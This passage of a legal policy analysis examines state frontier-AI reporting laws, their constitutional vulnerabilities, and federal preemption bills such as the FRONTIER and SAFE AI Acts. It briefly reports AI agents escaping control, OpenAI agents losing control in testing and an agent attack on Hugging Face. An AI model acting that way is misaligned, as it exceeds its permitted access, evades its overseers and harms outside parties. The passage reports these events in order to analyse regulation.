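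Frontier reporting laws require far less than that. A developer writes a short account of an incident or a summary of its own assessment, and the state gets no standing access to its files. The doctrine is more relevant to investigations. Attorney General Bonta has sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the state's subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

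If OpenAI challenged the subpoenas on constitutional grounds, *Morton Salt* would support most of the state's requests. An account of each of those 80 events is plainly relevant to whether OpenAI's safety claims were true. OpenAI would have a stronger argument that a demand for every log its agents ever produced is too broad.

The Illinois audit comes closest to an inspection, because an outsider examines internal records every year without any suspicion of wrongdoing. The auditor is a private firm, but courts can treat a private search as the government's if the law requires the search, as the Supreme Court did in 1989 with railroads' drug tests of their employees. Illinois can reply that the developer chooses the auditor and can make the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises. If the developer refuses the audit, the attorney general has to go to court to impose a penalty,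 so a judge can hear the developer's objection, as *Patel* requires. Companies that sell shares to the public have also had to hire outside auditors for decades.

### Ranking the grounds

A challenger's best argument depends on which duty it challenges. For each kind of duty, the table ranks the four grounds for a challenge from strongest to weakest.

| Rank | Publish a framework | File a confidential report | Submit to an audit |
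|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compelled speech: the company must explain its views on risk in public | Compelled speech: a fair argument against risk summaries, a poor one against incident reports | Search: an outsider reads internal records every year |
| 2 | Trade secrets: redaction removes most of the problem | Search: the state demands information, but in small amounts | Compelled speech: the company must publish the auditor's findings |
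| 3 | Interstate commerce: the same duty for companies everywhere | Trade secrets: a claim only if officials release the material | Trade secrets: the auditor sees everything, but the company can control copies |
| 4 | Search: the state takes no records | Interstate commerce: very low cost | Interstate commerce: the highest cost of the three, but still small |

The speech claim against published frameworks poses the greatest risk to the states, though it would probably fail under current law. The search claim ranks first among the claims against audits, mainly because the audit itself compels little speech. A challenge to the published audit findings could be harder to defeat in Illinois than elsewhere. In 2006, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois struck down a law requiring stores to put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because deciding which games were explicit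 was a matter of opinion. Deciding whether a developer has departed "materially" from its framework also involves some judgment, though much less.

Even a successful challenge might remove only part of a law. Since *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a company that wants a court to strike down a whole statute on First Amendment grounds has to show that the statute's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. SB 53's incident reports are so factual that they would help the rest of the law survive such a challenge. A legislature can further improve a law's chances by stating that each duty remains in force if a court strikes down another.

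Lawmakers can reduce the risk of losing a free-speech challenge by asking companies for methods, results and the safeguards in place, without requiring them to declare a model safe or unsafe. They should define the harms in physical and financial terms, because adding misinformation or bias to the list of catastrophic risks would bring a law much closer to the statutes that lost in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*. A precise list of topics also helps defend a law against a vagueness claim, as it did for AB 2013. Under such a law, however, a company can report its results accurately without saying whether they worry its engineers, which may be what an agency most needs to know.

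Against the other challenges, a state can help its case by letting developers redact trade secrets, requiring a court hearing before any penalty for withholding records, and including a territorial limit like New York's. A state that later wants to publish more should apply the change only to new filings. The agency can also strengthen the state's case by recording how it uses the reports. If Cal OES can show that a quarterly summary led officials to question a developer or warn another agency, a judge will more readily believe that the state needs the next one.

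## Federal preemption and the bills in Congress

Congress can preempt a state reporting law even if the law survives every constitutional challenge, but it has not passed a statute that does so for frontier AI. In 2025, members of Congress considered blocking state AI laws without replacing them, and in mid-2026 they proposed replacing some of them with a federal version. The newest bills would add federal duties and leave stronger state laws in place.

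### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also write a provision that displaces certain state laws, which is called express preemption. Courts then interpret the provision, so which state laws remain in force can depend on a few words.

Even without a preemption clause, federal law overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. This is called conflict preemption. The first kind of conflict is hard to prove. In 1963 the Supreme Court let California keep out avocados with less than 8% oil, although federal rules treated some of them as ripe, because growers could satisfy both governments by picking later. Similarly, a developer that must report to New York within 72 hours and to the federal government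 within seven days can file both reports. An obstruction claim would be more plausible if, for example, Congress promised to keep developers' reports secret and a state published the same reports.

Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so thorough that states cannot adopt even rules that match it. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2012 when it struck down an Arizona law that made it a state crime for immigrants to break federal registration rules. Congress has passed no comparable body of law on frontier AI, so state reporting laws currently have little federal law to conflict with.

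A president cannot fill that gap with an executive order alone. An order can displace state law only if it draws on a statute or the president's own constitutional powers. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas was not bound by a memorandum from President George W. Bush telling state courts to comply with an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. The White House's best precedent is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which the Court blocked a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. That law interfered with agreements the president had made with foreign governments over Holocaust claims, whereas SB 53 interferes with no such agreement.

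### From the moratorium to Executive Order 14365

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their rules but would not have created federal ones. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1 (Dunne, 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*). House leaders then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill and gave up in early December.

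President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, on the grounds that the laws burden interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. CSIS notes that the order also outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws".

The funding threat has legal limits because Congress sets the conditions on federal grants. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that refused to help with immigration enforcement, since Congress had not authorized that condition. An agency has more freedom when a statute lets it choose among applicants.

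The order's most relevant provision for reporting directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. An agency rule can preempt state law only within the power Congress gave the agency. The Supreme Court enforced that limit against the FCC in 1986, in a case about how telephone companies account for aging equipment. The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, so it would have to explain why that authority covers a developer's tests for biological weapons risk.

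The Justice Department's most prominent case so far is the xAI suit it joined against Colorado's AI Act, which covers automated decisions in areas such as hiring. By early December, no suit by the task force against the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws had become public, so the courts had not ruled on its arguments against them.

The order may have had more effect on legislators than on judges. Dunne credits it with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but gives no evidence that it was the cause. Texas narrowed its main AI act before passing it in mid-2025, months before the order. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later in the month the order came out, and Illinois still enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

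In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law. According to CSIS, it called for a light-touch framework that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. It also advised Congress not to create a new rulemaking body for AI, according to *A View from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Most of the bills that followed did not follow that advice.

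### California's substitute for preemption

SB 53 itself allows Cal OES to avoid duplicate incident reports by adopting a regulation that accepts a developer's compliance with a comparable federal standard. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates SB 53, so the state attorney general can still sue.

Cal OES must withdraw its acceptance if the federal standard no longer qualifies. If a later president revoked the standard, as Trump revoked Biden's order, the state duty would return. But if Congress preempted the state laws and the federal agency then neglected its own rules, developers could be left with no working duty.

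The incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October would probably not qualify because they let each company set its own criteria for severity. A federal statute with a 72-hour deadline would qualify much more easily. Even then, California's decision would bind only California, where the developer would still have to publish its safety framework and transparency reports.

### The Great American AI Act

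Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. LawAI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner and that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded Trahan to join. The act would have applied mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would have required them to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits, and report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

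The draft would have made CAISI, the government's AI testing center, permanent by statute. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would have authorized $100 million a year for 2027 through 2029. That is ten times the center's 2026 appropriation and more than the Institute for Progress thinks it needs. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

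In return, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call (2026) reported that state laws on the use or deployment of models would have survived, but California's AB 2013, on training data, would not have. According to Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), "development" meant whatever a developer does before deployment. The draft could therefore have preempted a state duty to assess a model before release, but might have left in place a duty to report an accident involving a released model.

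The American Civil Liberties Union argued that this distinction would leave states with little real power. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026) explains the argument that a developer may build a violation of state law into a model during training, and that by deployment it may be too late to fix. The objection is strongest for reporting, because most of the information the state laws require comes from tests done before release.

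The draft also limited state enforcement. The federal government could have frozen a state attorney general's suit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

Three weeks later, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a much smaller bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act. It would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. The department would choose which models to cover, after consulting developers and other experts, and would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require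 Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill's reach would depend almost entirely on which models the department chose. On the day Moran introduced the bill, the House science committee voted 35 to 0 for a voluntary program at NIST to record AI flaws and failures, Hecht and colleagues note.

### The FRONTIER Act of July

Obernolte and Trahan replaced the frontier part of their draft with the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with Representatives Erin Houchin, Scott Peters and Scott Franklin. It was still before House committees when LegiScan's *US HB9925* last recorded its status. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue:

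| Tier | Test over the previous 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond training compute | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework; annual audit; registration; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

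The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with modest sales, which can avoid the larger duties under state law. A start-up with no sales would still fall outside the upper tiers, no matter how much it spent. A new under secretary of commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the agency could not extend the law to efficient models trained with less compute.

The incident rules are much broader than the states'. A developer would have to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Anthropic's visa applications would probably have qualified, although the bill does not define "loss of control". The 72-hour deadline would start when a company learned enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. The June draft had allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

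The bill would also give federal officials more information than states receive. A company that redacted a published document would have to send the full text to the under secretary. For very large developers, the verification organization would report at least every six months on whether the company had followed its own framework, as the Illinois audit does, and also on whether its safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions, because there is no agreed way to weigh a medical advance against a small chance of a pandemic.

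An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary of commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

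Ordinary reporting violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day. A report filed 30 days late could cost $30 million, while California caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue, but a federal suit over the same violations would take priority.

The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office wrote in a summary that the clause was aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and a developer would cite that summary in court, although the word "new" could suggest that existing laws survive. The clause does not mention shutdown orders, so a state might still be able to create a shutdown power like the one Governor Newsom's administration has proposed.

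Reactions were better than in June. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, praised the narrower preemption and stronger audits in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, pointed out that the bill never mentions CAISI and does little to set up the office that would replace it as the main federal body.

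That omission is serious because of the bill's timetable. The under secretary would have 180 days to open a reporting channel and write minimum requirements for frameworks, and companies would have a year to publish their frameworks. The very large developers' assessments would start only after the office had licensed an organization with room for new clients. If preemption took effect on the day the president signed the bill, developers could go up to six months without having to report incidents to anyone. Some commenters on the bill therefore asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases.

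### The bills of late 2026

After AI agents escaped over the summer, members of Congress proposed stronger federal powers and stopped demanding that federal law override state law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three current bills. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws.

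| Bill and sponsors | Evaluator | Power to block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June (Obernolte, Trahan) | Licensed private organizations | Injunctions against companies that break the rules | Development laws preempted for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July (Obernolte, Trahan and three others) | Licensed private organizations | Temporary orders for imminent catastrophic risk | Preempted on transparency, audits and incident reports |
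| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organizations | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | Stronger laws stand |
| MONITOR Act, December 3 (Schiff) | Independent organizations | Release requires approval | Stronger laws stand |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government staff inside companies | Secretary of commerce can block release | Stronger laws stand |

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. She is still talking with Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a license for each advanced model. The Trump administration has used export controls to restrict particular models, but the June order disclaims mandatory licensing. Hashim and colleagues therefore overstate the present position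 when they say they think the bill would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties: Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and companies could not use a model internally or release it until it met government standards. CAISI could make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could therefore ban fully automated AI research. No state law gives officials a comparable power.

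Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A clause to that effect would rule out field preemption, but a state law could still conflict directly with federal law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a clause preserving state claims did not protect a claim that obstructed federal policy on airbags. If the federal government approved a model and California ordered its developer to shut it down, the developer would probably cite that case. State reporting duties are much less likely to cause such a conflict.

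The SAFE AI Act would give the secretary of commerce emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in early 2027, those measures would begin in the second half of 2028. All pending bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and his administration has asked for preemption.

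### One national rule or several

Supporters of preemption argue that developers should not have to follow different rules in every state. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in June that without a federal law, innovators would have "to navigate dozens of legal regimes". By Dunne's count, states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, but most of those laws deal with other subjects. Only three states have comprehensive reporting laws for frontier developers, and Dunne describes them as a coherent set with shared definitions and core duties. The argument for preemption based on differing state rules is therefore weak for now, though it would be stronger if many more states added their own audits or testing methods.

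A single rule would also make reports easier to compare. An analyst could count incidents across companies if every company used the same definition, form and deadline. Congress can get most of this benefit without displacing any state law by requiring all developers to file a federal form, wherever they are based.

OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* makes a stronger case for federal involvement. The federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing and experts on weapons and cyberattacks, which no state emergency office can match. A federal official may recognize that a model's output matches a secret weapons program, which a state official would not know to look for. This is a good reason for developers to report to the federal government, but not for stopping them from also reporting to California.

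Federal expertise would also need staff and money. OpenAI's plan would turn state requirements into national law and then preempt the states. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up. The institute suggests that, with about five frontier labs to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

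The states' main advantage is that they have already passed laws, and California's is in force. CSIS treats the states as test beds whose results should inform a federal law. They have tried different deadlines, an audit requirement and a registration system, and Congress borrowed from all of these in the July bill. The states' experience has also shown that California defines an incident too narrowly, a mistake worth avoiding.

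Federal measures have been less durable. The reporting duty that Biden imposed on developers, for example, was revoked. A statute would be harder to undo, but an administration could still leave the responsible office unstaffed, write weak standards or decline to sue. If state laws remained in force, developers would still have to report to state officials, who do not answer to the president. Preemption would be easier to defend once a federal agency had opened its reporting channel, hired people to read the reports and shown that it would enforce the law.
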